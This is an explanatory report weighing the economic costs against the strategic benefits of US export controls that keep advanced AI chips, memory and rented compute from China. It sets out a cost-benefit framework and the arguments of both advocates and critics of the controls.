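# Whether denying a rival access to frontier AI infrastructure is worth its economic cost

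## What is being denied, and how the choice is set up

Frontier AI infrastructure is the equipment companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence models. It includes specialised chips and their memory, the machines that make the chips, the data centres that house the chips, and the resulting models. Companies in the United States and allied countries supply most of the parts that are hard to replace. Since October 2022, the American government has used export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, technology or services across a border, to keep the most powerful of these parts from China.

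A policy of denial refuses a rival access through a ban, a licence requirement or a limit on renting. The refusing state's companies lose customers, its allies lose trade, and the rival may retaliate. In exchange for these costs, the state hopes to reduce the risk of a strategic loss, meaning harm to its security or power if the rival's AI matches or surpasses its own. Security officials, economists and chip companies disagree about whether the policy is worth its costs to the United States, and American policy has shifted back and forth with the debate.

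### From chipmaking machine to finished model

Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Graphics processing units, first designed for video games, do very many of these multiplications at once, and the American company Nvidia has redesigned them for AI. In 2017 it added a unit called the tensor core, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The first version could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, has doubled about every 1.4 years. American export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can do per second,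 in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H200, the best chip of its older Hopper generation, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of roughly 15,800.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory partly solves this by stacking memory chips beside the processor and linking them to it with a very wide connection. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to the same source, memory capacity and speed double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so memory becomes a tighter limit with each generation. A state that can design a good processor is therefore still constrained if it cannot obtain good memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

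Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories to make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips on a process tailored to Nvidia's designs. TSMC depends on a handful of toolmakers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American companies supply other tools that a modern plant needs.

Training a major AI model takes thousands of chips, which operators link in a data centre so that they work as one machine. People in the field use "compute" to mean the number of working chips, weighted by speed. Operators can also rent compute out, so a Chinese company can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia. This is called remote access. Megaspeed International of Singapore has sold compute to Chinese companies in this way from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated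 Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the file, and others keep it private and sell access to the model over the internet. Copying a file is far easier than smuggling a chip, which is one reason the United States has mainly restricted hardware.

So few companies hold these positions in large part because of fixed costs and accumulated skill. A new plant or scanner takes many billions of dollars and years of trial and error, so whoever is ahead sells to nearly everyone and spends the proceeds on the next generation. Software also helps keep Nvidia ahead, because programmers have been writing AI code for its CUDA system since long before the current boom, and moving that code to another maker's chips takes work. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the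 performance gap, but not enough to shift the market.

American law extends this commercial position beyond American territory. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai may need an American licence even though it never enters the United States. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first set of AI chip rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, puts a foreign-made chip under American jurisdiction when two conditions hold. First, the chip must meet the performance threshold and be made either from listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is made from them. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to China. Since practically every advanced plant uses American tools or design software, the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip in the world.

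### The sequence of rules, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022. The Biden administration required licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. Officials would refuse most applications for the chips.
- October 2023. Nvidia had responded with the A800 and H800, chips with slower links that fell just outside the first limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the limits to catch them, and applied the requirement to the foreign branches of Chinese companies as well.
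- December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced private models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave most exporters until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration then told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.
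- April to August 2025. The Trump administration demanded licences for the H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia had made for China, and so stopped its sale. In July it said it would grant the licences after all, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of the revenue in return.
- December 2025. President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January, with case-by-case review in place of near-automatic refusal; a 25 per cent tariff on such chips followed, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes.
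- November 2026. A new rule extended licensing to data centres anywhere that rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. It also formally ended the January 2025 system, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department acknowledged that the system "has never been enforced", a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from the new rule.

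Congress may soon add to the list. *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, in The Business Times, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to let three bills be added to the annual defence authorisation bill. He was the last leader whose consent was needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would further limit what ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to Chinese chipmakers. None of the three was law in early December, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

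The controls have changed substantially. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that allowing exports of the H200 would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The purpose of the controls has changed too. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes a narrow security instrument turning into a general tool for trade bargaining, and warns that other governments may conclude that American security is for sale. No version of the policy has lasted a year and a half, so any estimate of its lifetime cost has to assume how long it will last.

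### The decision in one line

The choice can nevertheless take a compact form:

Deny if Δp × L > C.

Δp (read "delta p") is how much denial reduces the probability of a strategic loss. It equals the probability of the loss if the United States sells minus the probability if it denies, both measured to the same future date. L is the size of the loss, in the same unit as the costs, such as dollars. C is the total cost of denial over the life of the policy, with costs in later years discounted to present value. The left side is the expected benefit of denial.

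The left side is an expected-value calculation, like the one a cyclist might make when deciding whether to buy a $60 lock for an $800 bicycle. Suppose the chance of theft this year is 15 per cent without the lock and 5 per cent with it. Her expected loss is 0.15 × $800 = $120 without the lock and 0.05 × $800 = $40 with it. The lock saves her $80 on average and costs $60, so she should buy it, even though it will make no difference in nine years out of ten. To pay for itself, the lock would have to cut the risk by $60 ÷ $800, or 7.5 percentage points. This break-even probability, C ÷ L, is often the more useful figure, because people who cannot agree on Δp can still agree on how large it would have to be.

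Now suppose that a gang of thieves moves into the district in the week she buys the lock. Her risk with the lock is 15 per cent, the same as it was before she bought it, so a before-and-after comparison would make the lock look useless. The right comparison is with the 30 per cent risk she would now face without it. What would have happened under the other choice is called the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it. Both sides of the chip debate can make the mistake of ignoring it. Chinese models have improved a great deal since October 2022, but they would have improved without controls too, perhaps faster, so their progress does not show that the controls failed. Nor can we conclude that the controls worked because American companies still had the strongest models in 2026, since those companies might have kept their lead anyway.

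Δp can depend heavily on the date to which it is measured. Suppose that denial only delays Chinese parity, the point at which the rival's AI matches the leader's, from 2029 to 2033. Δp is then very large if measured to 2030 but zero if measured to 2035. The delay may still be worth a good deal if the leader uses the time well or if the loss is smaller when it comes late, but then denial changes the size of the loss as well as its probability. The benefit becomes p₁L₁ − p₂L₂, where the first pair describes the world with sales and the second the world with denial. The one-line formula assumes that L is the same in both.

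The expected-value calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. A government that fears an irreversible defeat may reasonably pay more than the expected value to avoid it, as people do when they buy fire insurance. This is a reason to give L more weight, but it does not raise Δp.

Δp may not be positive. Denial could lead a rival to build a chip industry sooner than it otherwise would, or deprive American chipmakers of the revenue that pays for their next generation of chips. If such effects outweigh the effect of withholding compute, Δp is negative, and the strategic loss is more likely under denial than under sale. The policy then does harm even if it costs nothing, and the harm grows with L because L multiplies Δp. People who argue for denial mainly by stressing how terrible the loss would be therefore also need to show that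 Δp is positive.

C is uncertain, like the strategic gain, because it depends on the sales that would have taken place without the denial. It can look more certain because lost revenue appears in company accounts and strategic loss does not. If chips are scarce and another customer takes every unit that China cannot have, the seller loses little. If Beijing already discourages its companies from buying, an American ban adds little to the loss. The Business Times reports that Nvidia, which had permission to sell the H200 to China in 2026, had stopped doing so by its autumn results and was telling investors to expect nothing from the country, although it had taken $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October. The other parts of C are even harder to estimate. They include research that goes unfunded because profits are lower, foreign buyers who design American parts out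 of their products, and retaliation.

Both sides of the inequality depend on how many chips would have reached China if sales were allowed. If that number is close to zero, denial costs almost nothing and prevents almost nothing, so an advocate cannot claim both that China would not have bought the chips anyway and that the ban has held China back. A critic who says the ban costs a fortune in lost sales likewise concedes that it keeps a great deal of compute out of Chinese hands, unless China finds the same compute elsewhere.

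Finally, the answer depends on which two policies the inequality compares. One option is to compare denying both Blackwell chips and the H200 with selling both. Another is to compare denying the H200 with selling it when Blackwell is already unavailable, which makes both Δp and C smaller. Denial can be worth its cost in the first comparison but not in the second.

### What the government has put on paper

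When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first chip controls in 2022, the only economic effect it estimated was 1,700 extra licence applications a year. Standing presidential orders direct American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations and to quantify them where possible, but the bureau classed the controls as exempt because they concerned a military or foreign affairs function.

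The 2023 tightening did count as a significant regulation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in the text its duty to weigh costs and benefits. But the figures it gave were again for paperwork: 3,000 notifications a year under a new exemption, 950 hours to prepare them, and 200 licence applications. The bureau added that its earlier forecast of 1,700 applications had been too high. For the January 2026 rule that reopened the H200 trade, it estimated 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of form-filling a year.

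None of the three rulemaking statements contains an estimate of lost or regained sales, or of any change in the probability of a strategic loss, and none cites a study that does. The law does not require the agency to provide these estimates. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment before they take effect, so the agency also does not have to analyze their effects on small businesses, as it normally would.

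The Bureau of Industry and Security has described the benefits of denial qualitatively, and its description has changed. In 2022 it named particular harms, saying that China used advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to track its own citizens. By January 2026 it cited the need to maintain "technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. These are different losses, and they call for different values of L. A weapons laboratory may need only a modest number of good chips, so a policy aimed at the harms named in 2022 has to keep nearly all such chips from reaching China. Leadership depends on each side's total compute, so a seller can protect it while still letting some chips through.

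## The case for denying access

Advocates of denial think that Δp is clearly positive and L is enormous, so the United States should accept the lost sales. Most of them reach this view by the same six steps:

1. Compute limits what a rival's AI can do.
2. China cannot make enough compute for itself.
3. A chip sold to China therefore adds to its total.
4. A larger total brings China nearer to parity.
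5. Parity in a technology with so much military and economic weight would cost the United States dearly.
6. The lost sales are small beside that cost.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), have done the most to document China's shortage of chips and the effect of selling them to China. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, put more weight on the dangers of parity. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from controls that hold them back, so its claims are most useful where independent evidence supports them.

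Outsiders can check the claims about compute and Chinese production against test scores, factory output and company accounts. How quickly extra chips would close the gap between the two countries' models is partly a forecast. Any estimate of the harm from parity is a judgement about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and the claim that lost sales are small depends on it.

### Why a sold chip adds to the total

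AI models improve fairly steadily as developers train them with more compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) reports that the compute used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country whose supply of compute stops growing therefore soon falls behind.

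McGuire also thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the one clear American advantage. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he calls chip controls the only American policy that can slow China's AI. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic similarly told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

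McGuire and Anthropic also quote Chinese executives who complain of a shortage of compute. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials who call the controls futile because, it says, they are probably trying to influence Washington. But executives who want American chips also have a motive to complain, so both kinds of public statement are weak evidence, and production figures are better.

McGuire's strongest evidence concerns Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced foreign tools. According to McGuire, SMIC is still limited to a class of process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of its chips, but had only enough of this memory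 to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. McGuire doubles the highest public estimate of Huawei's output to be safe, assumes rapid growth, and still finds that Huawei would reach only 2% of Nvidia's compute in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the same percentage but appears to take it from McGuire's analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

If Chinese factories can already sell every AI chip they make, an imported chip does not displace a Chinese one. This point is central to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) because it answers the claim that American sales would deprive Huawei of customers. Beijing's procurement rules also reserve part of the market for Chinese chips. IFP does not expect sales to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Anthropic notes that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the export controls.

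Selling chips to China could also leave the United States with less compute. Hopper and Blackwell chips need much of the same memory and factory capacity. When these are scarce, Nvidia can fill Chinese orders only by making fewer chips for everyone else.

All of this assumes that Chinese companies will buy the chips. IFP expected them to buy the H200 in large numbers, since China made nothing as good and had not restricted it, yet by the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it there. McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. That may be right, but chips that Beijing refuses add nothing to China's computing power.

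### Why total compute matters more than the best chip

President Trump refused to sell China Blackwell chips but allowed the older H200. Advocates of denial think export controls should limit total compute rather than the speed of each chip, because a buyer can usually make up for slower chips by linking more of them. McGuire therefore compares total compute, counting five chips as equal to one that is five times as fast.

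IFP estimates that, for training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 gives about 70% as much performance per dollar as the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip. A Chinese company could therefore match an American training supercomputer for roughly 50% more, and Beijing would probably pay part of the difference. For running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, IFP finds the two chips about equal on many tasks, with up to a fivefold advantage for Blackwell on others. Nvidia has advertised a thirtyfold advantage, but IFP points out that this figure compares single chips without adjusting for price, under conditions that favour Blackwell. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

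Chip quality could matter more in future. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips such as the H200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers. If developers learn to train large models this way, matching an American cluster with H200s would cost about five times as much, on IFP's figures. Even then, banning only the best chip would not cap China's total compute. IFP estimates that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in newly made compute from at least 21-fold to at most 6.7-fold.

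### From a fixed lead to the largest possible lead

The United States once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so older products became safe to sell as American technology advanced. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's adviser called this a "sliding scale" and announced a different aim. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan said, the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

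Suppose that each generation of chips is three times as powerful as the one before. Under a two-generation rule, the leader's chips are always nine times as powerful as the best ones the rival can buy. If the leader freezes the limit instead, the gap grows to 81-fold after two more generations, unless the rival learns to make better chips itself. The 2022 controls barred chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and kept the limit frozen as newer chips came out.

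The H200 has about nine times the processing power that the limits allow, and McGuire argues that approving it effectively ended the 2022 aim. The new policy resembles the old sliding scale but cuts the required gap to one generation.

A larger lead is also worth different amounts under the two aims. A government that wants to be two generations ahead gains nothing from being three ahead, so it loses revenue for no purpose if it refuses to sell an older chip, while one that wants the largest possible lead sees some value in every refusal. Taken literally, Sullivan's aim has no stopping point, because it is to reduce risk as much as possible regardless of C. Anyone who uses it to guide policy still has to explain why each further increase in the lead is worth its cost.

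### How a lead compounds

Advocates usually answer that a lead grows by itself. In Anthropic's account, researchers discover better training methods by running experiments, which require compute. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements, which raise the value of every chip it owns. AI models also do a growing share of this research, so a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner.

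A hypothetical example shows how quickly an advantage in chips could compound through research. Suppose American developers have ten times as many chips as Chinese developers, and their research doubles what they get from each chip every year. Chinese developers, who can run fewer experiments, get only 50% more from each chip every year. After three years, the Americans get eight times as much from each chip as at the start, and the Chinese get about 3.4 times as much. The effective gap has grown from tenfold to almost 24-fold, although the ratio of chips has not changed.

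The example assumes that discoveries stay where researchers make them. Anthropic itself says that American models are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, a small gap given the large American advantage in hardware. It blames smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed these channels.

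So the compounding argument supports a broader policy than a ban on chip sales. The November 2026 rule on rented compute is a step towards one, and it also requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their users, the Associated Press reports. Distillation is harder to stop with chip controls, though Anthropic argues that copying a model this way still takes a minimum amount of compute. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls more important. That position is consistent, but if good Chinese models are always treated as a reason for tighter controls, they can never count as evidence that controls do not work.

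### What parity would cost

Advocates fear both that China will overtake the United States and that it will draw level, and these dangers need separate arguments.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei considers the prospect of China moving ahead. He pictures future AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic gives the example of its Claude Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software weaknesses and combine them without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

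The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China* reports Amodei's view that two equally powerful AI states would be less stable than two nuclear ones, because each might believe it could win a war. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate.

Michael Horowitz, another fellow at CFR, says in its discussion of the H200 that many American military leaders believe Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. If they are right, even a temporary delay would be valuable.

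Amodei also sees a lead as time that companies can use to make AI safer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that companies could not slow down while adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that it could not overtake in the meantime. But a country that spends six months of its lead on testing has six months less of military advantage, so an estimate of L that counts both benefits in full counts those months twice.

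Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that chips will underpin national power, and they want states to guard them like enriched uranium. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states rather than from China, though they also want stronger enforcement against smuggling, including into China, and oppose selling chips to anyone who can pay. They would have Washington encourage China to secure its own chips, much as it helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They doubt that a very large lead is safe, because they expect a superpower that is falling far behind to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Their work therefore supports the claim that compute is a good point of control, but gives a reason to doubt that the largest possible lead is the right aim.

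### The price of lost sales

Observer reports that Amodei asked at Davos whether the United States would sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing made a profit. By comparing chips to nuclear weapons, he assumes much of what the earlier steps have to prove. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but H200 chips are dangerous only in large numbers, and many would probably go to ordinary commercial work.

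A more careful argument is that chips are scarce, so other customers may buy the ones China cannot. This holds only while demand exceeds supply, which may not be the case in the later years of a long ban.

McGuire and IFP also argue that selling chips to China could cost American companies business elsewhere. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China, which he attributes to the chip shortage at home. With plenty of H200s, Chinese cloud companies could offer subsidised data centres to developing countries and take customers from American ones, so part of Nvidia's gain would come out of other American companies' revenue. To protect trade among allies, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely while denying them to adversaries. He supports the Match and Overwatch bills as a first step.

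Advocates have done much less to estimate the cost of denial than to measure China's shortage. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, but he uses the figure to judge how many H200s China might buy, not what the ban costs. An advocate may not need an exact figure if L, the damage from parity, is large enough. If that damage would be a hundred times the cost of denial, denial breaks even by lowering the probability of parity by one percentage point. For a sceptic who puts the damage at only five times the cost, the required reduction is 20 points.

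## The case for selling

Most people who favour selling chips to China also want the United States to keep its lead. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition", and that it should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Supporters of sales think Δp is small or even negative, because a ban protects the American lead for a few years at most and then helps to erode it.

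Supporters of selling advanced chips to China give three reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first is that sales to China pay for the research behind the next American chip. The second is that Chinese developers who build on American chips and software stay dependent on them. The third is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market in which to grow. These reasons rest on different facts, so any one could be right even if the other two are wrong.

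Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling and has an obvious financial interest in it. He resigned on 12 November 2026, as ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports, amid scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible export violations, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated Huang but would continue its own investigation. A week later he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports. He denies that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted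 chips to anyone diverting them.

These events bear on how well Nvidia checks its customers, but they don't weaken its argument that sales to China would hold back Huawei. People outside Nvidia make the same argument, including David Sacks, who made it as President Trump's AI adviser, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

### Revenue for the next generation

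Designing a new chip costs about the same no matter how many the company sells, so more customers mean more money for the next design. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the American market alone is too small to support a globally competitive chipmaker. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion for 2026, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*.

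An American sale in China may also deprive a Chinese competitor of revenue it would have spent on research. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* supports the H200 sales partly for this reason, but objects to the government's 25 per cent charge on them because it leaves American companies with less to reinvest.

A study by Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost revenue, profit and stock-market value once export controls covered their Chinese customers. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the finance scholar Marco Macchiavelli cites the study as evidence that exporters cannot easily replace those customers.

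That result may not apply to Nvidia while AI chips are scarce. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. That month Huang said all its forecasts assumed no business in China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia can probably pay to develop its next chip without Chinese customers, and much of any extra profit from selling to them might go to shareholders. The argument is stronger for smaller suppliers, and it would be stronger for Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

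Replying to Macchiavelli, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that controls cost American companies sales, but think the relevant measure is how those companies stand relative to their competitors. They worry less about a missed sale to Huawei than about foreign suppliers stepping in and helping China reach the frontier, which would let Chinese products displace American ones worldwide. They propose getting allied governments to impose the same controls.

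Suppose an American chipmaker spends $20 billion a year on research and its Chinese rival spends $10 billion, a ratio of 2 to 1. A ban cuts the American company's research budget by $1 billion. If its former customers buy from the rival instead and this adds $1 billion to the rival's research budget, the ratio falls to 19 to 11, or about 1.7. If the rival has no spare chips to sell, those customers go without and the ratio falls only to 1.9.

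Nvidia's customers in China include AI developers that compete with American ones. A ban on sales to them can therefore weaken Nvidia against Huawei while strengthening American AI developers against Chinese ones. Looking at relative position is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to sell until we decide which companies to compare.

### Customers who would find it costly to leave

A switching cost is the money, delay and retraining needed to change suppliers. Switching is worthwhile only if the yearly saving, multiplied by the number of years it lasts, exceeds this cost. Suppose a Chinese laboratory could save $10 million a year by switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, but would have to spend $30 million rewriting and testing its software. If it replaces its chips every two years, it would save only $20 million before it had to choose again, so it would stay with Nvidia.

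With AI chips, much of this cost comes from moving code off Nvidia's CUDA, which works directly with the main American toolkits for building models, such as Meta's PyTorch. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is built around Huawei's own toolkit. ITIF points out that developers who have made the costly move to CANN may not want to move back. A ban forces the laboratory in the example to spend the $30 million. Returning to Nvidia would require rewriting the code again, so the switching cost would then help Huawei keep the customer. A two-year ban could therefore lose Nvidia a customer for much longer, and C should include the sales lost after the ban ends.

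Huang thinks the damage would spread beyond China. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first (partial transcript in Ray Data Co, 2026). DeepSeek publishes its weights, so companies anywhere can use its models. If those models ran best on Huawei's chips, companies that adopted them would have a reason to buy the chips too.

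John Villasenor expects future AI systems to divide their work between data centres and devices such as phones, cars and factory equipment (*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*, Brookings, 2025). Huawei already sells a great many devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Villasenor thinks customers there will choose American chips for their data centres as long as those chips are clearly better, but that many will prefer to buy everything from Huawei if the gap narrows. This danger depends on Huawei having chips to export, and McGuire's production figures suggest it will not have them for some time.

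Patel doubted that selling to China creates lasting dependence. He said that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any maker's chips, and that Tesla and Apple have sold widely in China without locking in their customers. Huang replied that computing is different, according to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026). He pointed to x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, and ARM, its counterpart in phones, both of which have lasted for decades.

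Huang is right that computing standards can last, but his examples may overstate Nvidia's hold on the biggest buyers. Thousands of companies write programs for x86, and users couldn't easily leave it until all of them adapted their programs. A large AI developer has only a few models to move, and PyTorch handles much of the work of writing code for a particular chip. If the developer buys 100,000 chips, a $30 million switching cost comes to $300 a chip, which is small compared with the price of the hardware. Switching costs probably do more to keep universities and small companies on Nvidia, but their compute matters less to the strategic balance.

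Macchiavelli values dependence because it gives the United States leverage, and he thinks export controls throw that leverage away. But leverage is hard to use more than once. A Chinese company that watched Washington stop H20 sales and then allow them again within months may conclude that it will have to leave Nvidia eventually, and that it's cheaper to do so before the next ban than during it. Dependence will last only if buyers believe the United States will rarely use that leverage.

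### How sales could keep a rival small

Chipmakers improve with practice, which economists call learning by doing. As engineers make more chips, they find the causes of faults and raise the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 60 large chips. At a yield of 30%, it produces 18 working chips at about $556 each. At 60%, it produces 36 at about $278 each. A company can therefore lower its cost per chip next year by selling more chips this year, but its costs stay high if it sells few.

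An established supplier can sell so widely, or so cheaply, that a newcomer never reaches the scale it needs, a strategy called entry deterrence. Suppose, with invented figures, that Huawei must spend $5 billion to develop each generation of chips and earns $5,000 per chip above manufacturing cost. It has to sell one million chips to break even. If Chinese companies want 1.5 million chips and a ban leaves Huawei as the only supplier, it makes a profit of $2.5 billion, which it can put into the next generation. If Nvidia is allowed to compete and wins 60% of the market, Huawei sells 600,000 chips and loses $2 billion.

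Sacks defended resuming H20 sales to China in July 2025, saying that the United States was not selling China its best chips and that the sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to win a bigger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Huang told investors that year that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

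Villasenor agrees that Huawei would have invested in AI chips anyway, but he expects it to invest more when a shortage of American chips gives it a larger market. As evidence that this had already happened, Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of Joe Biden's presidency, SHINE reports. Some of that fall might have happened without export controls, though, since Beijing was already supporting its own chipmakers.

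### When deterrence works

Deterrence works only if the newcomer needs the sales to survive. In the example above, a subsidy of $2 billion per generation would keep Huawei in business however many chips Nvidia sold. Beijing can afford far more. ITIF itself notes that the Chinese government set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024. American competition would make Beijing's programme more expensive without stopping it. But subsidies can't fully replace customers, who find faults and write software, so Nvidia's sales might still slow Huawei's learning.

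The newcomer must also be short of customers rather than chips. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, as IFP and McGuire argue, Nvidia takes no business from it. ITIF disputes that there is a general shortage. It says China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity and a surplus after several years of rapid construction. But it also reports strong Chinese demand for the H200. Both claims can be true if the idle capacity is mostly weaker chips, but then the H200 would give Chinese developers something they lack, which is what advocates of denial fear.

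ITIF would combine chip sales with strict controls on the machines that make chips, arguing that it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". Huawei would then have fewer customers and worse factories. But the better the controls on machines work, the fewer chips Huawei can make and the less business Nvidia can take from it, so chip sales do the most to hold Huawei back when those controls are leaking.

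Nvidia deters Huawei best by selling good chips cheaply, but it earns the most for research by charging as much as buyers will pay, so the first and third reasons for selling conflict on price. The government's 25 per cent charge weakens both reasons, because Nvidia must either raise its price, which helps Huawei compete, or accept a smaller profit. The chips also have to be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer them, and better chips give China more compute with each sale.

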